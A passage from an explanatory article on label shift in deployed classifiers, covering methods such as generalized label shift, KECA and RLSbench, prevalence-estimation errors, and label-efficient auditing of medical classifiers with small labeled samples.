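TV(p(z|y), q(z|y)) ≤ [w_max e_S + e_T + √(8D)] / q_min

where D now compares the weighted source representations with the deployment ones. If the share of positives falls from 50% to 10%, the match is perfect and the classifier is wrong on 1% of each dataset, the distributions within a class can still differ by up to 0.28. At a prevalence of 1%, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. It also contains e_T, the deployment error rate, so using it to verify GLS would require the labels that the method is meant to do without.

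Luo and Ren match the classes directly. Their method, KECA, treats the classifier's predictions on deployment images as labels and uses a kernel distance to match each predicted class with the same class in the source. Its accuracy is 65.9% on Office-Home with the larger shift, compared with 61.2% for IWCDAN, and 71.4% on VisDA, compared with 65.8%. The IWCDAN figures are from 2020, and KECA's network has additional layers, so the matching method may not explain the whole difference. Matching by class without weights gives 64.9% on Office-Home, only one point less than the full method.

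However, a swap cannot be detected from predicted labels. In the example, the deployment cases that the classifier labels A look exactly like the source cases of class A, so KECA would find a perfect match for both classes. The method needs a classifier that is mostly right before matching begins, so Luo and Ren first train on source data alone for 40 passes. Accuracy was much lower without this step.

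Large pretrained models could supply predictions that depend less on the source data. CLIP, for example, was trained on captioned images and can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes a method that uses such predictions to guide the matching, with a special role for the most confident ones. If the encoder swapped two classes that CLIP recognizes, CLIP's predictions would differ from the classifier's. But if CLIP is confident more often about one class than another, selecting confident cases will distort the apparent priors. The lower bound also applies to any method that matches whole datasets, however good its starting representation. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) notes that how well the features of such models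 work in this role has not been fully investigated.

### Is a new representation necessary?

Luo and Ren also argue that GLS is necessary for successful transfer. They show that if the representations within a class differ between the datasets, the probability of each class given the representation must differ too, even after reweighting. Their theorem assumes that the weighted source priors differ from the deployment priors at least as much as the weighted source representations differ from the deployment ones. With correct weights, the priors are equal, so the assumption requires the weighted source representations to match the deployment ones exactly.

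In the common-factor case, where the scores of every class change in the same way, GLS fails for the scores, but each patient's corrected probability of illness is still right. The theorem does not apply because the weighted scores no longer match. Luo and Ren call their assumption mild and prove that it holds whenever GLS does, but this does not help to judge cases where GLS fails.

Tasche reaches a different conclusion in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, which asks what GLS implies for the original inputs. Suppose the representation keeps all the information about the class, so that p(y|x) = p(y|z) and q(y|x) = q(y|z). GLS says that the probabilities given z need only the usual correction by class weights:

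q(y|z) is proportional to w(y) p(y|z)

Replacing z with x on both sides gives the same correction for the original input. The original inputs then satisfy the common-factor assumption, a restricted form of factorizable joint shift, whatever the representation. Tasche therefore suggests that it may make sense to skip the search for a representation and estimate the priors with EM on the original inputs.

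This would avoid adversarial training and its self-confirming weights, but the representation must keep all the information about the class, for both the source and the deployment data. Nobody can check that without deployment labels. Tasche thinks the condition is likely to hold at least approximately, because developers try not to lose predictive power.

Tasche's analysis also assumes that any input that can occur at deployment could have occurred in the source data. This is plausible for a table of symptoms and test results when only their frequencies have changed. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed GLS partly for cases where this assumption is false, such as computer renderings and real photographs, which have no images in common. A classifier trained on the renderings has to extrapolate to the photographs, and EM cannot correct the resulting probabilities by reweighting the classes.

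## 560 pairs of datasets in which priors and inputs both change

A new hospital may differ from the old one in its patients, its equipment and the prevalence of the disease, all at once. Label shift is then false, but ill people at the two hospitals probably still have a good deal in common. Relaxed label shift expresses this as an assumption. The class priors may change freely, while the class-conditional distributions may change only by a limited amount:

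D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε for every class y

Here D is some measure of the distance between two distributions, and ε is a small number. If ε is zero, the condition is ordinary label shift.

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of classifiers under this condition, *RLSbench*. They acknowledge that the bound is hard to verify from finite samples. Comparing the distributions within a class requires deployment labels, and even with labels, measuring a distance between two distributions of images takes a very large sample.

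The prevalence isn't identifiable when ε is small either. In the three-score example, a prevalence of two thirds looked like one third because ill people's scores had changed by a total variation distance of 0.3. Smaller changes cause smaller errors, but we still can't tell from the unlabeled data which change took place. The benchmark therefore tests how well methods work on real data, where they aren't guaranteed to work.

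### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 14 datasets: eleven of images, one of online comments and two of tables. Together they provide 56 pairs of source and deployment data, and the inputs within a class change for a different reason in each dataset:

- The pathology images show lymph-node tissue with or without a tumor. Some of the deployment images come from other hospitals, with different patients, stains and scanners.
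- The hospital records, which serve to predict readmission, come from different periods, so treatments and record-keeping may have changed.
- The census data come from different states and years.
- Four image collections resemble an extreme change in case mix. The source and deployment images of a class can show different subtypes, such as two species of ape.

To change the priors as well, the researchers resampled the deployment data by class. They drew the new class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that sum to one. Smaller values of its parameter α produce larger changes. If ten classes each have the parameter α, a class's share typically differs from 10% by 3 percentage points when α is 10 and by 12 points when α is 0.5. The benchmark uses four values of α from 10 down to 0.5, plus the original proportions. With two draws at each of these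 five levels, the 56 pairs become 560.

Garg and colleagues compared 13 adaptation methods, which use unlabeled deployment data to adjust a classifier. Some, such as DANN and its weighted version IWDAN, match representations. Others use self-training, in which the classifier learns from its own predictions on deployment data. A third group makes small adjustments to a trained classifier once it is in use.

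The researchers trained more than 30,000 models. They selected models by their accuracy on held-out source data and kept each method's settings the same across datasets, since a real user would have no deployment labels to guide these choices.

### Adaptation that makes a classifier worse

Under severe changes in the priors, most adaptation methods were less accurate than a classifier trained only on source data. This is expected for DANN, because matching whole datasets with different priors forces errors. But Garg and colleagues found the same weakness in self-training and in methods that adjust an already trained classifier.

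One of the latter, BN-adapt, shows how this can happen. Many neural networks rescale their internal features using averages from the source data, and BN-adapt replaces these with averages from the deployment data. This helps if a new scanner has made every image brighter. But if ill people have become rarer, that also changes the averages, and the rescaling removes part of a real difference. Realigning a mammography program's scores to their old percentiles has the same drawback.

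Self-training can fail when a class becomes rare. At a prevalence of 1%, more than four fifths of the people flagged by the classifier from the first section are healthy. Self-training on these flags then uses the healthy people as examples of illness.

Weighted methods such as IWDAN did not do consistently better here, although they should be less vulnerable because they estimate the new priors during training. In slides about their benchmark, Balakrishnan, Lipton and colleagues rank the methods by average accuracy over all severities. On tabular data, IWDAN and the similar IWCDAN both rank below the unadapted classifier. On image data, IWDAN ranks just below plain DANN, and IWCDAN ranks just above its unweighted version.

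In the digit experiments, by contrast, IWDAN beat DANN on all 100 transfer tasks. But the digit study used deployment labels to select its models, and digits are easier to classify than most of the benchmark's images. If the classifier starts out with more errors, IWDAN's weights are more likely to settle on wrong values, which training then reinforces.

### Resample, then reweight

Garg and colleagues propose a simpler correction, which works with most adaptation methods:

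1. Draw source cases so that every class appears equally often.
2. Label the deployment cases with the classifier's current predictions, and draw them so that every predicted class appears equally often. Repeat this in each pass through the data.
3. Apply the adaptation method to these two balanced samples.
4. After training, estimate the deployment priors with a label-shift method such as BBSE or EM, and adjust each case's class probabilities to them.

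The first two steps reduce the difference in priors before the method tries to match the datasets. Suppose half of the source cases and 10% of the deployment cases are ill, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. In the deployment data, two thirds of the people it flags are ill, as are about 1% of those it doesn't flag. Drawing equal numbers from both groups gives a sample in which 34% are ill, short of the intended 50%. This still lowers the minimum error that DANN's matching forces on the deployment sample from 40% of cases to 16%. As the classifier improves, the sample should move closer to balance.

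The resampling achieves much less for a rare disease. At a prevalence of 1%, only 15% of flagged people are ill, so only 8% of people in the "balanced" deployment sample are ill. Matching it to a source sample in which 50% are ill would still cause errors on at least 42% of cases. Screening programs, where fewer than 1% of people may have the disease, would need a much more specific classifier before this step could help.

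The fourth step is necessary because a classifier trained on balanced data gives probabilities for a balanced population. The step uses label-shift estimators even though the label-shift assumption does not hold in the benchmark. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that this violates the conditions under which the estimators are known to work, and say they tried them anyway to see how useful they are.

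The procedure often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the priors had changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they had not. Resampling helped most methods. The benefit of reweighting depended on the method and on how much the priors had changed, which makes sense because a wrong estimate of the priors does the most harm when they have changed little. On images, ordinary matching methods with both resampling and reweighting clearly outperformed IWDAN, IWCDAN and the self-training method SENTRY, all designed for data in which priors and inputs both change.

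No combination was best for every type of data. On images, FixMatch with both corrections was the most accurate. FixMatch is a self-training method that learns from confident predictions and requires the same answer for a heavily distorted copy of the image. On tables, a matching method with both corrections came first. On text, it was best to reweight the classifier's probabilities without adapting the classifier itself.

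### Choosing a method without deployment labels

A hospital would therefore have to choose a method for its own data. Garg and colleagues used accuracy on source data to decide when to stop training. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that this loses accuracy compared with using deployment accuracy, and that the loss grows as the change in priors becomes more severe, which is when adaptation matters most.

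In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) studied in more detail how to choose a method's settings without deployment labels. Their benchmark covers 51 shifts in images, text, tables and biomedical signals, with 20 methods that don't require deep learning and three that do. They selected each method's settings using several scores that need no deployment labels, then using the labels themselves for comparison. Selecting with the labels gave clearly better results. They also note that many earlier papers published accuracies that are too high because they did not select settings realistically.

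The examples in earlier sections imply that these scores can be high even when the classifier is wrong. One score rewards confident predictions, but a classifier can be confident and wrong. Another, circular validation, adapts the classifier to the deployment data, treats its predictions there as labels, then adapts back to the source data and checks whether the original source labels return. If both adaptations swap the same two classes, every source label returns and the score is perfect, although every deployment prediction is wrong.

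Reweighting source errors is a third option, but the correct weights depend on the kind of shift, which Lalou and colleagues say is often unknown in practice.

### How wrong the estimated priors are

For someone who wants the prevalence itself, accuracy is only indirect evidence. Balakrishnan and colleagues give a bound on the error of BBSE's weights when the inputs within classes have changed and the samples are unlimited:

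length of (ŵ − w) ≤ k × κ × length of w × TV

Here w is the vector of true weights, ŵ is its estimate, and k is the number of classes. The condition number κ of the confusion matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. TV is the largest total variation distance, across classes, between the classifier's outputs within a class before and after the change.

Suppose half of the source cases are ill, the true prevalence at deployment is 10%, and the false positive rate has risen from 0.05 to 0.08. TV is then 0.03 and κ is 1.19. The bound limits the error in estimated prevalence to 4.6 percentage points, and the actual error is 3.2 points. This limit is useful for two classes, but with 100 classes and the same TV, the permitted error is at least three times the length of the weight vector, which makes the bound almost uninformative. Calculating TV also requires deployment labels.

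The bound depends only on the classifier's outputs, so the estimate will be nearly right if the outputs for each class stay much the same, even if a new hospital's images look very different. Adapting the classifier can achieve this and can also improve κ by separating the classes better. In the benchmark, adapted classifiers often gave better estimates of the priors than unadapted ones on images and tables, but not on text.

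Many comparisons of estimators change only the priors. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compared their new method with EM, with a relative of BBSE, and with simple counting on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They drew class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution 50 times at each severity and resampled the photographs by class to match, which keeps the label-shift assumption true. The most accurate estimator in such a test may not be the most accurate when the assumption fails.

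González and colleagues measured estimation errors when the label-shift assumption fails, using Amazon reviews of books and electronics. A classifier trained on 5,000 reviews judges whether a review is positive, and six estimators use its outputs to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. Reviewers praise and criticize different things in books and electronics, so changing the product changes the inputs within both the positive and negative classes.

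The table shows the average error in percentage points for four of the estimators when half of the source reviews are positive. "Average probability" is the uncorrected mean of the classifier's probabilities. In the first two rows, source and deployment contain the same mix of products, so label shift holds.

| Products, and true share of positives at deployment | Share flagged | Two-class formula | Average probability | EM |
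|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix, 25% | 7.7 | 1.8 | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| Same mix, 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Books to electronics, 25% | 19.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 12.4 |
| Books to electronics, 50% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| Books to electronics, 75% | 6.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 8.6 |
| Electronics to books, 25% | 2.9 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| Electronics to books, 50% | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Electronics to books, 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

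EM is the most accurate estimator when label shift holds, but over the six rows with new products it has the largest average error, 14.9 points. The error from counting positive predictions averages 11.6 points. It is only 2.9 points in one row, probably because two mistakes cancel. Counting normally overestimates a low share of positives, but the classifier trained on electronics seems to call too few book reviews positive.

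Averaging the probabilities works best when the true share stays at 50%. González and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift, under which those probabilities remain correct. But these rows are an easy test for an estimator that tends to stay near the source prevalence, because assuming no change would give zero error.

Replacing the products completely is also an extreme case. When the share of books differed by 50 percentage points between source and deployment, EM's error was 2 to 3 points at true shares of 25% and 75%, while counting's was 7 to 10 points. Most of these source sets contained reviews of both products. Even a small overlap seems to help. With a true share of 25%, EM's error fell from 12.4 to 6.3 points when either the source data included 10% electronics or the deployment data included 10% books. For a hospital, this suggests collecting at least some source data from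 every scanner and patient group it expects to encounter.

An imperfect correction can still be worthwhile if the priors have changed a lot. When the share rose from 25% in the source data to 75% in deployment and the products changed from electronics to books, EM was wrong by 21 points and counting by 34.

### When one event changes both

RLSbench fixes how the inputs within each class differ, then draws the new priors at random, so the severity of the change in priors is independent of the severity and direction of the change in inputs. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the priors, but in most of the clinical changes in earlier sections, priors and inputs change together. A move to primary care, for example, makes the disease both rarer and milder.

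The resampling is also hard to interpret for some of the datasets. Many of the inputs that predict readmission or income are not effects of the outcome, so label shift would be unlikely even within one hospital or state. The benchmark changes the share of readmitted patients while keeping the patients in the deployment data typical of their class, and a hospital might never see such a change.

González and colleagues simulated a common cause in a separate experiment. Two thirds of the positive reviews in their source data were about books and the rest were about electronics. To change the prevalence at deployment, they added or removed only positive book reviews. At a prevalence of 25%, all the positive reviews were about electronics, and at 75%, about 89% were about books. They compare this to counting plankton, where a whole group often becomes more common because one of its species does.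 An outbreak of one form of a disease would be similar.

The estimators that correct for the classifier's errors were less accurate than under label shift, while simple counting and averaging were more accurate. To see why, suppose the classifier recognizes 90% of positive book reviews and 70% of positive electronics reviews, with a false positive rate of 20% for both. Its sensitivity in the source data is 83%.

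| True prevalence | Share flagged | Two-class formula | Share flagged if label shift held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 35.8% |
| 75% | 70.8% | 80.3% | 67.5% |

The formula exaggerates the change, making a rise from 25% to 75% look like one from 20% to 80%, because the type of review that became more common is also easier to recognize. If the harder type had become more common, the formula would understate the rise. When the priors are drawn independently of the changes within classes, as in RLSbench, there is no systematic link between which type becomes more common and which is easier to recognize, and an average over hundreds of pairs would not reveal the effect of such a link.

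Changing the definition of a class can reduce accuracy even more. In another experiment, González and colleagues kept the reviews the same and changed how many stars counted as positive. Suppose all five ratings are equally common. If reviews with two or more stars count as positive in the source data but only five-star reviews count at deployment, the true share of positives falls from 80% to 20%. A label-shift estimator will probably still return about 80%, because the reviews are the same. All six estimators became less accurate as the two definitions moved further apart.

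Smaller tests with RLSbench may also miss what matters to a hospital. For users with limited computing power, Garg and colleagues recommend four image datasets and the census data, which together reproduce the main findings. These five datasets include neither the pathology images nor the hospital records.

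## Checking the assumption with a small labeled sample

Staff who learn the true class of some deployment cases can measure the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate on those cases and compare them with the source values. This comparison can detect even changes that unlabeled data cannot reveal. In the three-score example, a prevalence of two thirds looked like one third because half of the ill people scored like well people. Among 50 people with a confirmed illness, about 20 would have high scores instead of the 35 expected from the source data, and chance is very unlikely to explain that gap.

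If the error rates match, the prevalence estimate is probably sound, because BBSE needs only an unchanged confusion matrix. But matching rates don't prove that the inputs within each class are unchanged. The new hospital's patients might have a different form of the disease that the classifier detects equally often, and the rates could diverge at a different threshold. EM uses all the scores, so a hospital that relies on it should compare the full distribution of scores within each class.

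A small sample can also hide a real difference between source and deployment rates. If the classifier flags 20 of 25 ill people, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 59% to 93%, which includes a source sensitivity of 90%.

### The cost of confirmed positives

To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, staff need about

number of ill people = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

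Buderer's formula gives 246 positives for a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of five percentage points. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence*, a study in Mozambique, uses this formula and divides the result by the prevalence to find how many people to examine. At 5% prevalence, 246 positives require about 4,900 randomly chosen cases.

*An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) uses exact binomial intervals and calculates that estimating sensitivity requires 5,280 cases, 264 of them ill. A margin of ten points would require 1,400. Estimating specificity requires far fewer cases when most people are well. At the same prevalence, 278 cases are enough to estimate a specificity of 80% to within five points.

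A hospital that could label a random sample of 4,900 would hardly need the two-class formula, since it could estimate the current prevalence to within 0.6 percentage points from those labels alone. The error rates are still worth knowing because staff can use them in later months if the prevalence changes but the error rates do not.

Checking for large changes takes far fewer labels. At 5% prevalence, 500 random cases include about 25 ill people and 475 well ones. With one-sided tests at the 5% level, the hospital would have roughly an 80% chance of noticing a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70%, and a similar chance of noticing a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 8%. The rise matters more here because it would add 3.4 points to the prevalence estimate, while the fall would subtract 1.2.

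### Sampling by classifier score

Most random cases are healthy people with low scores, who reveal little about sensitivity. Staff can instead divide patients by score and label more of those who are likely to be ill. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients are ill and the classifier flags everyone with a high score:

| Score | Patients | Ill | Labeled | Ill among the labeled, on average | Patients per label |
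|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 875 | 400 | 200 | 91 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 80 | 200 | 16 | 5.0 |
| Low | 8,125 | 20 | 200 | 0.5 | 40.6 |

The labeled patients are no longer typical, so each needs the weight shown in the last column. With these weights, the expected numbers of ill people are 400, 80 and 20, and the sensitivity is 400/500, or 80%. Without weights, it would appear to be 85%. *Agile Modeling* (2023) samples images by score but leaves out the weights, noting that the weight of a very large low-score group would be extreme. This gives a useful set of hard test images, but it doesn't measure the classifier's sensitivity in the population.

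The standard error in this example is about 5.6 percentage points, against 7.3 for 600 random labels. A random sample would need about 1,000 labels to match it. The reduction in error can be larger. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a check on a language model that finds paragraphs about topics such as wages. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

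Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also vary the chance of selection within each group, favoring cases that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Their estimate is

error rate = Σ (group's share of cases) × (average of z × p/q in the group's sample)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, p is a case's chance of selection if all cases in the group were equally likely, and q is its actual chance. On one collection of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On breast cancer data, 50 labels were worth about 80. The method doesn't always help, and on another set of digits it did worse than varying the chances without groups. These results are for the overall error rate, which is easier to estimate than sensitivity to a rare disease.

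A small sample still gives an imprecise estimate of how many positives are missed among low scorers. In the example, the 200 labeled low scorers will usually include one ill person or none. Each ill person found lowers the estimated sensitivity by about six points, from 83% with none to 77% with one and 71% with two. Even if staff find none, as many as 1.5% of low scorers, or about 120 people, could plausibly be ill, and the sensitivity would then be only 67%.

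Sampling by score also reduces the number of labels needed the least when the change can't be detected in unlabeled data. If some ill people now score like well people, most of them have low scores and are scattered among thousands of healthy patients. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that grouping by a poor classifier makes the estimate less efficient but cannot bias it, because people assign the labels.

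### Confirming a correction as labels arrive

Sometimes staff already have a correction in mind, for example because a disease registry suggests that prevalence has fallen from 50% to 10%. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, provides a test of whether new labels support such a correction. It starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it, for each labeled case, by

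corrected probability of the true class / original probability of the true class = w(y) / Σ w(j) p(j|x)

with the sum over all classes j. As in the first section's example, the importance weights w are 0.2 for illness and 1.8 for health, and an 80% chance of illness becomes 31%. The factor is therefore 0.31/0.80 = 0.38 if the patient turns out to be ill, and 0.69/0.20 = 3.46 if not. The test confirms the correction when the product exceeds 20. Two patients like this who turn out to be well, and a third whose original chance was 50%, would be enough, since 3.46 × 3.46 × 1.8 = 21.6.

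If the original probabilities are right, the average factor is 1, and by Ville's inequality the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. Staff can therefore check the product after every label and stop whenever they like, whereas an ordinary significance test used this way would give too many false alarms. The expected number of labels needed to exceed 20 is roughly log 20 divided by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corrected and original predictions. This is about eight labels if every patient's original chance was 50%, and more if the classifier was already nearly certain about most patients.

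Choi's evidence comes from simulated problems with numeric labels. When the original predictions were right, the test gave a false confirmation in 3.25% of runs of up to 200 labels. With 50 labels, it detected a shift of one standard deviation 96.3% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a test designed for exactly 50 labels. But when the true variance was twice that of the original model, the false confirmation rate rose to 36.45%.

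Confirmation means that the corrected predictions beat the original ones, which is less than it may seem:

- The correction may have the wrong size. Adjusting to a prevalence of 10% can win when the true prevalence is 20%, because the original 50% is even further off.
- The prevalence may not have changed at all. Suppose the classifier has always reported 80% for patients of whom only half are ill. The product would typically pass 20 after about 20 such patients.
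- Label shift may be false. If the inputs of every class change by a common factor, each patient's corrected probability is the same as under label shift, so the test can't tell the two apart.

Staff must also choose the correction before they see the labels they test it on. They could estimate it with BBSE, but only from a separate batch of cases.

### Guarantees for every class

If staff want a guarantee without assuming anything about the shift, they need labels from every class. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that return a list of plausible classes for each case. For every class, the list should contain the true class at least 90% of the time. Cut-offs calibrated separately for each class on source data still achieve this under label shift. Han and colleagues prove that if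 the shift is unrestricted, no method can achieve it from unlabeled data without making some lists unnecessarily long.

Their audit sets a cut-off for each class from confirmed deployment cases. The cut-off will be too strict if all m confirmed cases happen to be among the most typical 90% of their class, which has probability 0.9^m. To have 95% confidence in all K classes together, the method therefore requires

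0.9^m ≤ 0.05 / (2K)

This gives 74 labels per class for 60 classes and 91 for 345 classes. By the same formula, a two-class disease classifier needs 42 confirmed cases of each class, which takes about 840 random cases at 5% prevalence. With fewer confirmed cases of a class, the method puts that class on every list, which is safe but uninformative.

These are minimum numbers. With 79 labels per class, lists were still 4.4 times as long as those of a method without the joint guarantee, and with 149 they were 2.25 times as long. For cut-offs accurate to within ε, the total number of labels grows in proportion to K log K / ε², so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case.

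Rare classes increase the amount of labeling needed if staff can't choose cases by class. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labeling 31,395 random cases (an average of 91 per class) still left an average of 59% of classes without a usable cut-off.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use deployment labels to find where the old classifier fails. They train a second model on part of the labeled sample to predict whether the classifier is right about each case, and use the rest to calibrate lists of possible classes. Even if the second model is poor, the lists contain the true class at the intended rate on average, but the rate for a particular class can still be too low.

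### Slow alarms

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough and leave other cases to people. A certificate states that at least 90% of the answers in a group are right. If the true error rate is 5%, an 80% chance of getting a certificate requires 179 labeled answers for a single group, or 450 per group for fifty groups. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the 10% limit, it requires 13,407 per group.

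They also tested how quickly monitoring detects a change after certification, using requests to a digital assistant. They turned 2.5% of the confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests, so checking the inputs could not have revealed the change. The monitor labeled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 checkpoints. Within 2,000 "probes", it detected the change 11.3% of the time. This is most likely the share of simulated runs with an alarm, not the share of wrong answers caught, since it matches 17 of the 150 runs (30 for each of five models).

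The paper doesn't define "probes", which makes the result hard to apply elsewhere. If probes are requests, the monitor received only about 100 labels, and two or three new errors among them would be easy to miss. If probes are labels, the result is much more discouraging.

Delays in getting labels slow alarms further. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated an alarm that goes off when a classifier's precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, falls by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after performance declined when labels were immediate, but it never went off during the simulation when labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes.

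Precision is also a poor measure for checking label shift, because it falls whenever a disease becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay constant. Overall error can miss a real change in either one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the average loss at deployment exceeds the source loss by too much. Such a monitor would not have raised an alarm in the earlier example, where sensitivity dropped to 70% as the disease became rarer, because the overall error rate didn't change. Staff should track sensitivity and specificity separately.

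### Selective and imperfect labels

The first labels to arrive are rarely typical. Doctors probably confirm severe disease sooner than mild disease, so sensitivity may look too high in the first weeks. Comparing batches of patients after the same length of follow-up avoids this. Staff should also choose the audit cases themselves, including some that the classifier did not flag, because routine diagnoses often depend on the classifier's result.

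An imperfect reference test can make a sound classifier look faulty. Suppose the reference detects every ill person but wrongly diagnoses 2% of well people, and its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 1,000 people at 5% prevalence, the reference diagnoses the 50 ill people and 19 well ones. The classifier flags 45 of the ill people and about one of the 19 well ones, so its measured sensitivity is 46/69, or 67%. At 50% prevalence, the same calculation gives 88%.

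A fall from 88% to 67% would look like a serious violation of label shift, although only the prevalence has changed. Using the same reference test in both settings does not prevent this, but re-examining the 69 people with a positive reference result by a more reliable method would. If the classifier and the reference test make the same mistakes, for instance because the same scars cause errors in both, the classifier may instead look better than it is.

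### When to start an audit

A new scanner or a software update is a good reason to label some cases, and the hospital may not need many. In the earlier example of two scanners running side by side, the share of patients flagged on the new one was consistent with a sensitivity of either 100% or 60%. The first would mean that 75% of the flagged patients are ill, and the second 45%. Checking the diagnoses of about 30 flagged patients would usually show which is closer. Because the old scanner supplies the prevalence, the hospital doesn't have to search for missed cases among patients with low scores.

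After a change in testing policy, most of the labels should come from the people added by the change. If the imaginary town starts testing people without symptoms, only 2.3% of them will be infected, so finding 25 infections would require labeling about 1,100 of them at random.

A failed mixture test shows staff which scores to investigate. When 40% of patients had medium scores instead of the expected 20%, the prevalence could have been almost anything. Labeling 50 patients with medium scores would narrow this down:

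| What changed | Ill among patients with medium scores | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the scores of ill people | At least 71% | 43% to 100% |
| Only the scores of well people | At most 14% | 0 to 29% |
| Both, by the same factor in each bin | 28% | 28% |

Other combinations of changes are possible, so labels from the low and high scores would still be useful.

Some changes have no recorded date and don't affect the scores, so nothing would prompt an audit. A hospital can detect these only by labeling a few random cases every month. Forty a month comes to 480 a year, which is enough to notice a large fall in sensitivity at 5% prevalence, though perhaps many months after it happened.
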